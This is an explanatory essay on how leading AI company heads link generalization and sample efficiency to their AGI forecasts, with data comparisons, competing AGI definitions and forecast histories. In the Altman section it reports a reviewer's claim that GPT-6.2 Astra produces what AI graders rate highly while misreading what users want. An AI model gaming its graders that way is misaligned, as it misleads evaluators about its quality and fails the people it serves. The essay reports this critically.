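# What the Heads of Leading AI Companies Say About Generalization, Sample Efficiency and the Date of AGI

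## What do generalization and sample efficiency have to do with when AGI arrives?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is artificial intelligence that matches people at all kinds of mental work. Researchers define it in different ways and have no agreed test for it. The heads of four leading AI companies expect it within years, or at most two decades: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Several of them also concede that today's systems need far more data than people do, or fail at things people find easy.

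Those concessions concern generalization, which is performing well on tasks or situations unlike those met in training, and sample efficiency, which is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Both affect when AGI arrives because the world contains many more kinds of work than anyone has collected data on. If a system needs long, separate practice for each kind, AGI can arrive only as fast as developers build the practice material. AGI will arrive sooner if the system can carry skills over from one kind of work to another, or learn a new job from a handful of examples, because developers then won't have to build most of that material.

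### Learning the front desk

For example, booking appointments at a small veterinary clinic might be a new job for both a person and a model. Whoever does it must judge from a phone call how long a visit will take, which vet should see the animal and whether it can wait. The clinic also has habits that nobody outside it knows, such as never booking cats and large dogs for the same hour.

A new clerk draws on twenty years of conversation, school and odd jobs, while a language model draws on its pretraining. In this first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection, and a procedure adjusts its internal numbers (its weights) to improve the predictions. The collection probably includes veterinary textbooks and manuals for booking software. Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model attempts tasks, and rewards for success shift the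 weights toward whatever worked. For the clinic, developers could build a simulated front desk and have the model fill thousands of imaginary diaries. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a real case. After pretraining, the company used reinforcement learning to make separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields, then trained a single model to imitate them all.

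On the first morning, the manager gives the clerk a page of house rules and a dozen old bookings, and the clerk reads them and starts work. The model can do much the same if the page is in its input. This is in-context learning, which means adapting to information in the current input without any change to the weights. By the third month, the clerk knows which owners exaggerate and which ones wait too long to call. The model still has the weights it had on day one, and it loses anything it worked out along the way unless the software around it saves notes and feeds them back in. Unlike the clerk, the model lacks continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after a system has gone into use.

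Then somebody phones about an injured owl. No house rule covers owls, so the clerk has to generalize, perhaps by suggesting that the caller keep the owl in a dark box and contact a wildlife rescue centre. A model might give the same answer, but its training text might have contained that advice a hundred times. Because that text runs to trillions of words, outsiders can rarely tell whether a situation is new to the model.

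### How much more text does a model get?

The usual way to compare the sample efficiency of language models and people is to divide the amount of text a model trains on by the amount of language a person has heard and read. Developers count training text in tokens, the units a language model reads and writes, which are on average somewhat shorter than words. DeepSeek pretrained its open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives 400 million words as a rough upper bound on what a literate 20-year-old has heard and read, assuming about a million words of speech a month plus two or three books a week in the reading years. The model therefore trained on 82,500 tokens for every word the person took in, or about 62,000 words at the common rule of thumb of three-quarters of an English word per token.

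Other estimates of the human total change the answer considerably. In *How Many Words Do We Know?*, Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues (2016) estimated the total for someone who learned language only from conversation, and for a hypothetical person who reads 300 words a minute for 16 hours a day from birth.

| Language experience by age 20 | Words | DeepSeek-V4-Pro's text, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
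| Little speech, no reading (Frank) | 30 million | about 825,000 |
| Conversation only (Brysbaert and colleagues) | 234 million | about 106,000 |
| Plenty of speech and books (Frank) | 400 million | about 62,000 |
| Reading 16 hours a day from birth (Brysbaert and colleagues) | 2.1 billion | about 12,000 |

The higher human figures are probably overestimates. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), from a contest to train models on about as many words as a child hears, uses an estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year for children, including overheard speech. That is well below Frank's 12 million.

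Token counts also depend on the tokenizer. *Motif 3* (2026), a paper on another model, reports that the model's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers compared, because its own can pack several words into one token. An error of a fifth hardly matters beside a factor of tens of thousands. The amount of data DeepSeek used is not unusual. The newsletter Import AI (2025) gave about 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3, 30 trillion for Llama 4 and up to 35 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen models. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 500 billion.

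The division is unfair to the model because DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more knowledge of law, chemistry and programming after training than any one person has, and sample efficiency is about the data needed to reach the *same* level. It would be fairer to train a model on only as much language as a child receives. In 2023 Frank judged that models trained on human amounts of text produced incoherent autocompletion at best, with no in-context learning, while a child who has heard comparatively little language can still learn the rules of a new board game.

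*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) compares children and models more exactly. Frank trained small GPT-2-type models from scratch on up to 24 million words of talk with children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard, and compared their progress with vocabulary checklists that parents had filled in for 1,841 children. For both, he estimated an exponent linking experience to the odds of knowing a word. The models' exponents clustered around 1, which means that doubling the experience doubles the odds. The averages for the five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, and at an exponent of 10, doubling the experience multiplies the odds about a thousandfold. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a few years later the same child can learn "ibex" from one trip to the zoo. Frank notes that some of this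 speed-up may come from the brain maturing, and some may come from children using words they know to work out new ones. His models also had only 124 million weights, compared with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion, so the result is evidence about ordinary pretraining on little data and much weaker evidence about what a large model can do once trained.

Words are also only part of what people learn from. A child who hears "cup" is often looking at one, holding it or dropping it. Much of the talk comes from adults responding to what the child just did, whereas pretraining text is the same whatever the model predicts. A child's brain also has some structure before it learns anything. Developmental psychologists who hold the theory of Core Knowledge think infants have built-in assumptions about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and space. Nobody has a good way to convert any of this into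 tokens, so the ratio in the table is unreliable and we can't correct it.

Evolution probably can't explain the whole gap, though. François Chollet, the software engineer who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles, pointed out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that natural selection adds information to genes very slowly, and can only add information about features of the world that stay the same for a very long time. Evolution could explain why an infant expects a ball to keep existing behind a sofa, but it could explain how an adult learns booking software in an afternoon only through some general ability to learn.

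### Data, examples and computation

People who argue about whether AI is "inefficient" often have different quantities in mind. One is the data a model needs in training, which the ratio above measures. Another is the number of examples it needs once trained, like the dozen old bookings at the clinic. Computation, the amount of arithmetic needed for a given result, is separate from both.

A developer can reduce computation without reducing the amount of training data. When processing a million tokens at once, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token that the company's previous model did, but it was still trained on tens of trillions of tokens. The Chinese company Moonshot AI credits its Kimi K3 with about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of its predecessor, according to Beijing Fabu's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*. That figure describes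 how well computing power turns into ability, and it combines gains from the model's design, the training method and the choice of data. A developer can also use more computation to learn more from scarce text, as Frank did by training his models with twenty passes over the same 24 million words.

The distinction between training data and examples matters most for the AGI debate, because a model can be very poor on one and good on the other. Amodei gave a homely case in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, from early 2026. He recalled giving an early language model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern. In effect it fitted a line through the points, not very well, for numbers it had never seen. The model had needed a vast amount of text to get to that stage, and then it needed a short list. Amodei grants in the same interview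 that "there is an actual sample efficiency difference here" in pretraining, and adds that trained models are very good at learning within a long input. (He has an explanation for the difference, which likens training partly to evolution.)

The two are connected, since in-context learning has so far appeared only in models with very large training sets, or with training aimed specifically at producing it. Still, the amount of training data matters to the clinic's manager only if a dozen bookings aren't enough for the model. Someone would then have to collect thousands more, and a small clinic doesn't have them. A forecaster who expects in-context learning to cover nearly all such cases can accept that models need far more training data than people do and still predict an early date for AGI.

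### Chollet's definition of intelligence

For Chollet, efficiency in learning is what intelligence consists of. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* he defined it as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard the tasks are to generalize to. Roughly, each task contributes

*(skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)*

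and the system's intelligence is the average over the range.

Skill here is performance on new cases after practice has ended. It counts in the system's favour, but Chollet regards it as only the output of intelligence. He divides by prior knowledge and experience because either can increase skill. Suppose two clerks book appointments equally well after a week, but one of them had already run another clinic's desk for ten years. The novice has shown more intelligence, in Chollet's sense, by reaching the same skill while starting with less knowledge.

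The difficulty of generalizing is the least familiar part. Imagine that every practice booking was a twenty-minute vaccination. The simplest rule that fits them all is "give everyone twenty minutes". If next week brings only vaccinations, the rule still works and the difficulty is zero. If next week brings surgery, a litter of puppies and the owl, very little of the rule survives. Chollet measures this with program lengths. He takes the shortest program that would turn the simplest rule for the practice cases into a rule good enough for the new ones, and divides its length by the length of the shortest good-enough rule. In symbols,

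*GD = H(solution | training solution) ÷ H(solution)*

where *H* is the length of a shortest program and the bar means "given". The result lies between 0 and 1. No general method can compute the length of a shortest program, so the formula is a guide for designing tests, and nobody can use it to read off a model's score.

Chollet takes the range of tasks from human life. He doesn't think people are general in any absolute sense. For example, they are close to optimal at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map but bad at finding the longest.

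By this measure, a language model's pretraining counts against its score wherever it bears on the task. It makes little difference whether those trillions of tokens are classed as experience or as a stand-in for the prior knowledge evolution gave people, since both are penalized. A model that handled bookings as well as the clerk after the same dozen examples would still score lower if it had already read a thousand front-desk manuals.

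Whether learning efficiency is the right thing to measure depends on the purpose. Employers, for example, mostly pay for skill. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether that is all people ordinarily mean by the word. Chollet presented his definition as useful for research and did not claim it was the only true one.

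### Four definitions of AGI

AI leaders disagree in much the same way about how to define AGI. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", which he described in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Hassabis has long used AGI to mean a system with all the cognitive capabilities people have, reasoning that the human mind is the only proof so far that general intelligence is possible. OpenAI defined AGI in its 2018 Charter. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the ARC-AGI tests, defines it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

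| Source | What the system must do | Does learning efficiency count? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, "powerful AI" | Surpass Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, work alone for days or weeks through a computer, and run as millions of copies | Only through its effect on the work |
| Hassabis | Show every cognitive capability people have | Yes, since learning from little is one of them |
| OpenAI Charter | Act with high autonomy and outperform people at most economically valuable work | Only where the work requires it |
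| ARC Prize Foundation | Acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person | Yes, explicitly |

Even "as efficiently" needs a unit of measurement. *ARC-AGI-3* lists data, time, computation and risk as resources a learner might save, but it measures efficiency only by the number of moves a player makes in an unfamiliar game, which leaves out pretraining.

Suppose that in 2029 a company releases a system that beats specialists at most paid work, including scientific research, and runs millions of copies of it. The company trained it in practice environments for hundreds of occupations, but nobody built one for veterinary reception. In that job the system needs 400 corrected bookings to reach the standard a new clerk reaches after 30, and a month later it is no better. This system is powerful AI by Amodei's definition. It is also AGI by OpenAI's, assuming manual work doesn't count,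 which OpenAI's Charter doesn't specify. It clearly fails the ARC Prize Foundation's definition. It also fails Hassabis's, because people can learn from 30 bookings and keep improving. If the company fixes the fault in 2035, one observer will date AGI to 2029 and another to 2035, depending on the definition they use, even if they agree about every test result in between.

A system could also meet the ARC Prize Foundation's definition of AGI without meeting the others. It might learn any job as fast as an average school-leaver, but know no more than a school-leaver and cost ten times the salary to run. Such a system could not do Nobel Prize-winning work, and few employers would use it.

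## Why do Amodei and Altman expect the gap to close or stop mattering?

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. He then turned to what such a system might achieve in its first five to ten years, such as curing most diseases.

Amodei says little in the essay about how the system would learn. In one footnote he counts learning as part of intelligence, along with reasoning, planning and creativity. In another he notes that an AI might learn either temporarily from its input or through ordinary training, and that the speed of the physical world would limit both. He comes closest to an argument in a passage on neuroscience, where he describes the scaling hypothesis, the idea that a simple training objective and a lot of data can produce very complex behaviour. He calls it a high-level explanation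 of how intelligence works and why it evolved so easily. He takes the large amount of data for granted and doesn't ask why people need less.

### Between evolution and a lifetime

He took up that question in early 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He started from his 2017 memo, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he still believes. According to the memo, clever new methods matter far less than a few factors: computing power, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, numerical stability, and an objective that keeps rewarding improvement however large the system gets. Pretraining has followed this pattern for years. Amodei reports that reinforcement learning now follows it too, on mathematics contests and many other tasks. Scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time, so each doubling of training time adds about the same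 number of points.

Patel countered with an objection that he loosely attributed to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning whose essay "The Bitter Lesson" Amodei considers close to his own memo. In Patel's paraphrase, a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and computing, or custom-built practice environments, to learn to use Excel or a web browser. By this argument, if developers have to build in such skills, they are scaling the wrong thing.

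Amodei replied that the puzzle is real but probably doesn't matter. Evolution has already wired the regions of a newborn's brain to particular inputs and outputs, whereas a model starts with random weights. Training therefore has to replace part of evolution as well as part of growing up, and Amodei places it between the two. He places in-context learning between what a person learns over years and what they pick up on the spot. If he is right, comparing a model's trillions of tokens with one person's reading is misleading, because the tokens also have to make up for what the person inherited from evolution.

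The analogy suggests one good reason why the gap might not matter much in practice. Every new clerk at the veterinary clinic has to go through childhood and school, but a developer pays to train a model once and can then run millions of copies of it, so wasteful training is a fixed cost.

The analogy is weaker as a prediction. Evolution produced animals that keep learning all their lives, but the analogy doesn't guarantee that a long training run will produce a model that does. Amodei grants that some human ways of learning have no counterpart in language models, and the clerk's progress between the first morning and the third month looks like one of them. The analogy also conflicts with Chollet's point that nobody can have learned to use booking software through natural selection.

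### Practice environments for a fast learner

Patel then asked why companies pay for environments that teach a model to use Slack or one particular programming interface if models learn so well from their input. A clerk who learns quickly can pick up new programs without a simulator for each one.

Speaking only for Anthropic, Amodei said the company does not aim to teach its models every skill. He recalled that OpenAI's GPT-1 trained on a narrow collection of fiction, about a billion words, and that getting better at that collection did little for other kinds of text. He saw generalization begin only with GPT-2, which trained on a much broader range of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. He thinks reinforcement learning is at an earlier point on the same path. Developers started with mathematics contests, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks, and he expects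 this broader training to produce generalization.

This answers the charge of inconsistency, because a company might build five hundred environments to teach a model a skill that also works in new ones. Researchers could check whether the skill carries over by training models on ten, a hundred and a thousand kinds of task, and testing each model on kinds left out of its training. If Amodei is right, scores on the omitted kinds should rise as the number of kinds used in training grows. He gave Patel no such figures.

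The GPT-2 precedent also differs from training on practice tasks in a way that could affect the date of AGI. OpenAI could collect text that people had already written on the web, but there is no comparable stock of practice tasks with scoring, so developers have to build them. A model trained on much of the web also meets few entirely new topics, which makes it hard to tell whether it is generalizing or has seen similar material in training.

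### Can reading replace six months on the job?

Amodei also argued that today's methods may be enough without continual learning. Training gives a model far broader knowledge than he has, he said, on subjects from samurai history to electronics, and the model can then learn a particular job from its input. He compared this in-context learning to human learning on the job, but said it is a little weaker and shorter-term. By his estimate, a million tokens can amount to days of human learning, and he would need days or weeks to read a million words. He isn't certain that broad training and in-context learning will be enough to reach powerful AI, but he is confident they can earn trillions of dollars.

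Patel tested this with the example of his video editors, who spend months learning his taste and his audience's. He said a language model does perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of picking good clips from a transcript, and he can't coach it to improve as he could a person. Amodei answered that a future system would find what it needs by using a computer. It would watch earlier interviews, study the history of edits, read reactions on Twitter and question Patel and his staff. He thought unreliable computer use was one of the things holding this back, but noted that scores on OSWorld, a test of that skill, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in a year and a quarter.

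Amodei's best evidence came from programming. A new engineer might take six months to understand a large codebase, while a coding agent reads the code into its context. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, seldom complain that the model hasn't worked at the company for a year. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the codebase is a written memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei took this as a concession that reading can replace months of experience where the material exists.

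That seems right, but it doesn't help with jobs that depend on knowledge nobody has written down. The clinic has no record of which owners exaggerate. A system could ask the manager, as Amodei suggests, but it would have to know what to ask, and experienced people often can't put what they know into words.

Even with a complete record, a million tokens is only about 750,000 words, or 42 hours of reading at 300 words a minute. A clerk who hears a million words a month, the generous rate Frank assumed for children, takes in the equivalent of 8 million tokens in six months, not counting what the clerk sees. This is why Patel asked about contexts of 10 million or 100 million tokens. He pointed out that context lengths grew from about 2,000 tokens with GPT-3 to 128,000 with GPT-4 Turbo, then stayed in roughly the same range for two years. He also said that people report worse results with much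 longer inputs.

Amodei called handling longer contexts an engineering problem. A model trained on short inputs may do worse on long ones, so developers have to train it on long ones too, and then find enough fast memory to store the data it keeps about everything it has read. He mentioned longer contexts as one of several approaches to continual learning. He saw a good chance that Anthropic or others would solve continual learning within a year or two, which would mean by early 2028.

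### How sure is Amodei?

Amodei gave 90% odds of a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for powerful AI running as millions of copies, within ten years. Later in the conversation he raised that to 95% or 99%. He also had "a hunch", at about even odds, that it would take only one to three years. Combined with his original 90%, that implies a roughly 40% chance that it arrives in the fourth to tenth years. He didn't say what would happen in those years, but someone who was certain that existing methods were enough would presumably give them a lower probability.

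Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power if its chief executive believed this. Amodei answered that he is much less sure how quickly revenue will follow the technology. A company has to commit to data centres a year or two ahead, and one that planned for a trillion dollars of revenue and got 800 billion could go bankrupt. So Anthropic's relatively cautious spending is poor evidence that he privately expects a later date.

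He split his 10% doubt about the ten-year forecast in half. One half covers shocks such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys chip factories. The other half concerns work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR (the gene-editing method) or writing a novel.

### From checkable work to uncheckable work

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a computer can easily supply one when the work is code that must pass tests or an answer to a mathematics problem. AI systems have since proved open theorems, but proofs are among the most checkable kinds of work. Patel took Amodei's emphasis on checking as a sign that he didn't believe the models generalize, since people improve at work whether or not it can be checked. Amodei said the opposite was true, and that he is almost sure of the forecast because Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization"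 from checkable tasks to others, though he again gave no measurements. He would consider it a bad outcome if the skill carried over only partly to those other tasks.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured one uncheckable skill, judging which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. Four of the researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers agreed only 53% of the time, barely above chance. The test therefore uses only pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal in an estimated 77% of the 92 remaining pairs.

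The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time. No other model clearly beat guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the top models on tests of practical, multi-step work.

If skill spread easily from checkable work to this kind of judgment, the strongest coding models should have done better. But a single test of research judgment is weak evidence. With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. An answer counts as correct if it agrees with a few people who spent about ten minutes on each proposal, by one reader's count in the comments on *TASTE*. Nobody carried out the research to see which projects succeeded. The test also measures finished models, whereas a direct test of Amodei's claim would compare the same model before and after training on checkable tasks.

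Some of the details support Amodei's view. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, so some of its general reasoning ability probably carries over. It was also right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it got most of the other 18 wrong. On those, models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, although they were instructed not to. Developers may be able to correct this through training.

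Another result, from Baig and colleagues, is less encouraging for the argument about learning from context. When models were given examples of the researchers' preferences, some improved and others didn't. The models' written justifications often relied on crude shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A video editor who learned Patel's taste through such shortcuts would do badly on an episode unlike the earlier ones.

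### Altman's shorter argument

Altman's published case is much simpler. In his essay *The Intelligence Age*, from September 2024, he wrote that superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, might be "a few thousand days" away, which would mean around 2030 or a few years later. His reason was that deep learning had worked and kept getting predictably better with scale. In *Reflections*, from January 2025, he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood the term.

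Neither essay compares the data a model needs with what a person needs. If models keep improving with scale, a developer can make up for inefficient learning by supplying more data and computation. Amodei relies on this too, but he also describes how a trained model would learn an unfamiliar job, which Altman's essays do not.

By September 2026 OpenAI's leaders were talking about AGI as nearly achieved. When the company released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Zeeb 2026, *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained*). That is a looser claim than saying the model meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter.

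Altman was more guarded about the next model. Introducing GPT-6.2 in November, he praised its intelligence but said OpenAI had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with". Mowshowitz (2026) was harsher, writing in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wants, and that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one reviewer's judgment, though he reports that most feedback was also negative. If he is right, the model's skill on hard problems hasn't carried over to understanding ordinary requests, which an employer would quickly notice.

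### Does less computation mean less data?

Altman's argument and much of Amodei's depend on scale, but Anthropic recently disclosed that its models used less computation than outsiders thought. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that much of the recent growth in what models can do came from better algorithms, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including reinforcement learning, according to a clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

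It would be easy to conclude that the gap in sample efficiency is closing, but the figures don't show that. A standard approximation for pretraining is

*operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens*

A model that uses 500 billion weights for each token could train on 33 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did, with just under 10²⁶ operations. Mixture-of-experts models need fewer operations because they use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that many such improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so they would be of little use for training a model on what a child hears.

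In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published a curve showing that the company's pretraining loss has fallen over time. This loss measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. A newer model that reached a lower loss from the same number of tokens would be more sample-efficient, but a curve plotted against dates can't show this, because the newer models may have trained on more tokens. The loss also doesn't measure how many examples a trained model needs to learn a new job.

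Better algorithms might still close the gap later. According to IT之家, McCandlish thinks progress may speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. In early 2026 Amodei estimated that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by 15–20% overall, compared with about 5% six months earlier. Patel doubted such impressions and cited a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI but got about 20% less done. Amodei replied that the gain at Anthropic was unmistakable. Even if he is right, faster research will reduce the need for data only if companies use it for that purpose, and a company with plenty of text has more reason to look for algorithms that save computation.

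## Why do Hassabis and Sutskever give AGI dates if they think something is missing?

Demis Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever doubt that scale and longer inputs will be enough. Both think today's systems lack abilities that will require new research. Even so, Hassabis now expects AGI by about 2029, and Sutskever expects a system that learns as well as a person between 2030 and 2045.

### What Hassabis thinks is missing

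At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" AGI and said reaching it might take one or two more breakthroughs. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports what he said was missing: learning from just a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. That April he said systems also needed to be more consistent, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*.

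Some of these gaps overlap. The clerk at the veterinary clinic who knows by the third month which owners exaggerate has both kept learning and remembered what she learned. Amodei thinks a model with a long enough input may manage without continual learning. Planning overlaps less with the other gaps. A program can plan well at Go because the rules are fixed and it can work out exactly what each move will do. Outside a game, it needs a world model, which predicts how its surroundings will respond. Hassabis said in 2025 that researchers had made good progress on world models but still had to find the best way to combine them with planning, as The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade* reports.

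Hassabis calls today's systems "jagged intelligences" because they can be amazing when someone puts a question one way and fail at something elementary when the wording changes slightly. For the same reason, he told the All-In Summit in September 2025 that it was "nonsense" for competitors to call their systems "PhD intelligences". He granted that the systems have some PhD-level abilities, but said a general intelligence would perform at that level across the board, according to Windows Central's *Google DeepMind CEO dismisses claims of PhD-level AI as "nonsense"*. This inconsistency is a problem of generalization, because a model whose skill depends on the wording of the question has learned something narrower than the skill.

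The last item is invention. In January 2025 Hassabis asked whether a system that plays Go like a world champion could have invented Go, or come up with relativity from the information Einstein had. At Davos he stressed that his definition of AGI includes the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists.

### Did his forecast move?

| Occasion | What Hassabis said | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
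| Interview, January 2025 | "probably three to five years away" | 2028–2030 |
| Talk in London, 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| All-In Summit, September 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| Davos, January 2026 | A 50% chance within the decade; also "five to 10 years" | By 2030 or 2036; 2031–2036 |
| 20VC podcast, April 2026 | "very good chance of it being within the next 5 years" | By 2031 |
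| Stanford, June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take a year | 2029–2031 |
| *Wall Street Journal*, October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

Until the summer of 2026, Hassabis changed his phrasing more than his forecast. Most of these statements fit a date of about 2030 or slightly later, and when the 20VC interviewer asked whether AGI now looked closer than he had once thought, he answered "not really". The Davos remarks are the hardest to interpret because, if "within the decade" meant by 2030, even odds don't fit well with a range that starts in 2031.

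In October Hassabis shortened his forecast from "three to five years" to "two to three years" and told the *Wall Street Journal* that he keeps bringing his expected date closer, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). The middle of his range moved from mid-2030 to spring 2029 in four months. The new dates are still within the range he gave in January 2025, so the change looks large only when compared with the forecasts he gave in between.

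澎湃新闻 traces the new forecast partly to Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company Hassabis also runs. In February 2026, Isomorphic reported that its system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's earlier biology model, at predicting how drug-like molecules bind to proteins in the hardest cases. This result is a reason to expect faster science, but it is poor evidence about continual learning or learning from a few examples, because the system is specialized for designing drugs. Hassabis still thinks AGI will have to differ from current models by reasoning consistently and offering original ideas, according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026).

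### Dating a breakthrough nobody has made

Hassabis gives two reasons for confidence besides the small number of breakthroughs he thinks are needed. The first is that scaling still brings gains, though he says they are "a bit less" than at the start. The second is a forecast by Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him. In about 2010, Legg extrapolated computing power and progress in algorithms and predicted that AGI would take roughly 20 years. Hassabis thinks the forecast is "pretty much on track".

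Legg made that forecast publicly when most researchers considered AGI a dead end, and it now looks far more plausible than their view. But it is easier to check whether computing power is "on track" than whether AGI is, because nobody knows how much computing power AGI needs.

One objection is that nobody can predict when a discovery will be made. Researchers have been working for decades on some of the gaps Hassabis lists. Papers on hierarchical reinforcement learning, a way of planning at several levels of detail, go back to the early 1990s. His list may also be incomplete.

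The best reply is that a forecaster needs only a rate. An insurer can predict how many houses will burn down without knowing which ones. In his interview with Patel, Sutskever mentions four past advances: AlexNet (2012) and ResNet (2015), which both recognized images, the transformer design behind today's language models (2017), and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 (2024). That is three intervals in twelve years, or one advance every four years on average. Suppose that advances of the right size keep arriving at random at that rate. With *m* as the number of years divided by four,

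*chance of at least one = 1 − e⁻ᵐ*

*chance of at least two = 1 − e⁻ᵐ(1 + m)*

| Breakthroughs needed | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 53% | 71% | 92% |
| Two | 17% | 36% | 71% |
| Four | 1% | 4% | 24% |

The rate is a rough guess, because someone else would pick different advances and the field now has far more researchers and computing power than in 2012. Still, the calculation shows that the date of AGI depends heavily on how many breakthroughs are needed. Hassabis's October forecast is reasonable if AGI needs just one, but far too early if each of the four gaps he listed at Davos needs its own, unless the rate has risen several times over. He must therefore expect that one discovery will close several gaps, or that scale will close some of them.

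Forecasters can also predict dates that are too late. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that, one week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035. The objection is therefore a better argument for a wide range of dates than for a late date. Two to three years is a very narrow range for something that depends on a discovery nobody has made yet.

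### Sutskever's two students

Sutskever's range is much wider. He runs Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $3 billion by November 2025 and was doing research without selling a product. That month, in *Ilya Sutskever*, Patel suggested to him that models seemed smarter than their effect on the economy implied. Sutskever found this confusing too. He described asking a model to fix a bug. The model fixes it but introduces a second bug, and when the user points that out, the model brings back the first.

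He suspects that companies cause some of this themselves. Pretraining uses all the text available, but developers have to choose the tasks for reinforcement learning, and he thinks they often choose ones that resemble the published tests. He thinks practice on those tasks carries over poorly to other work because models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem ever set and then generate more. When Patel asked what had prepared the second student, Sutskever said only that some people have "it", so the analogy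 doesn't explain the difference between the two.

Sutskever also considered Amodei's explanation, that evolution did much of the learning in advance. He accepts it for sight and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but Sutskever thinks his own ability to recognize cars was already good enough for driving when he was five. Like Chollet, he doubts that evolution can explain how people learn recent skills, such as mathematics and programming. He concludes that people have a better method of learning than AI models do, and that inherited knowledge is the smaller part of their advantage. Evolution may have produced that method too, but if he is right, developers can't make up for its absence just by giving a model the knowledge that people inherit.

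Part of the method may be a value function, an estimate of how well things are going before the final result is known. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps, receive one score at the end and learn nothing until then. A chess player who loses a piece, by contrast, knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever thinks a similar inner sense lets the teenage driver learn without a teacher's grades, and that emotions supply some of it. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks.

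Sutskever thinks a value function would only make reinforcement learning faster, so it isn't the whole answer. He said he has opinions about the deeper principle but that circumstances made it hard to discuss in detail, so outsiders can't judge them. Publicly, he argues that people are proof that better learning is possible. But he cautioned that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make the method harder to reproduce.

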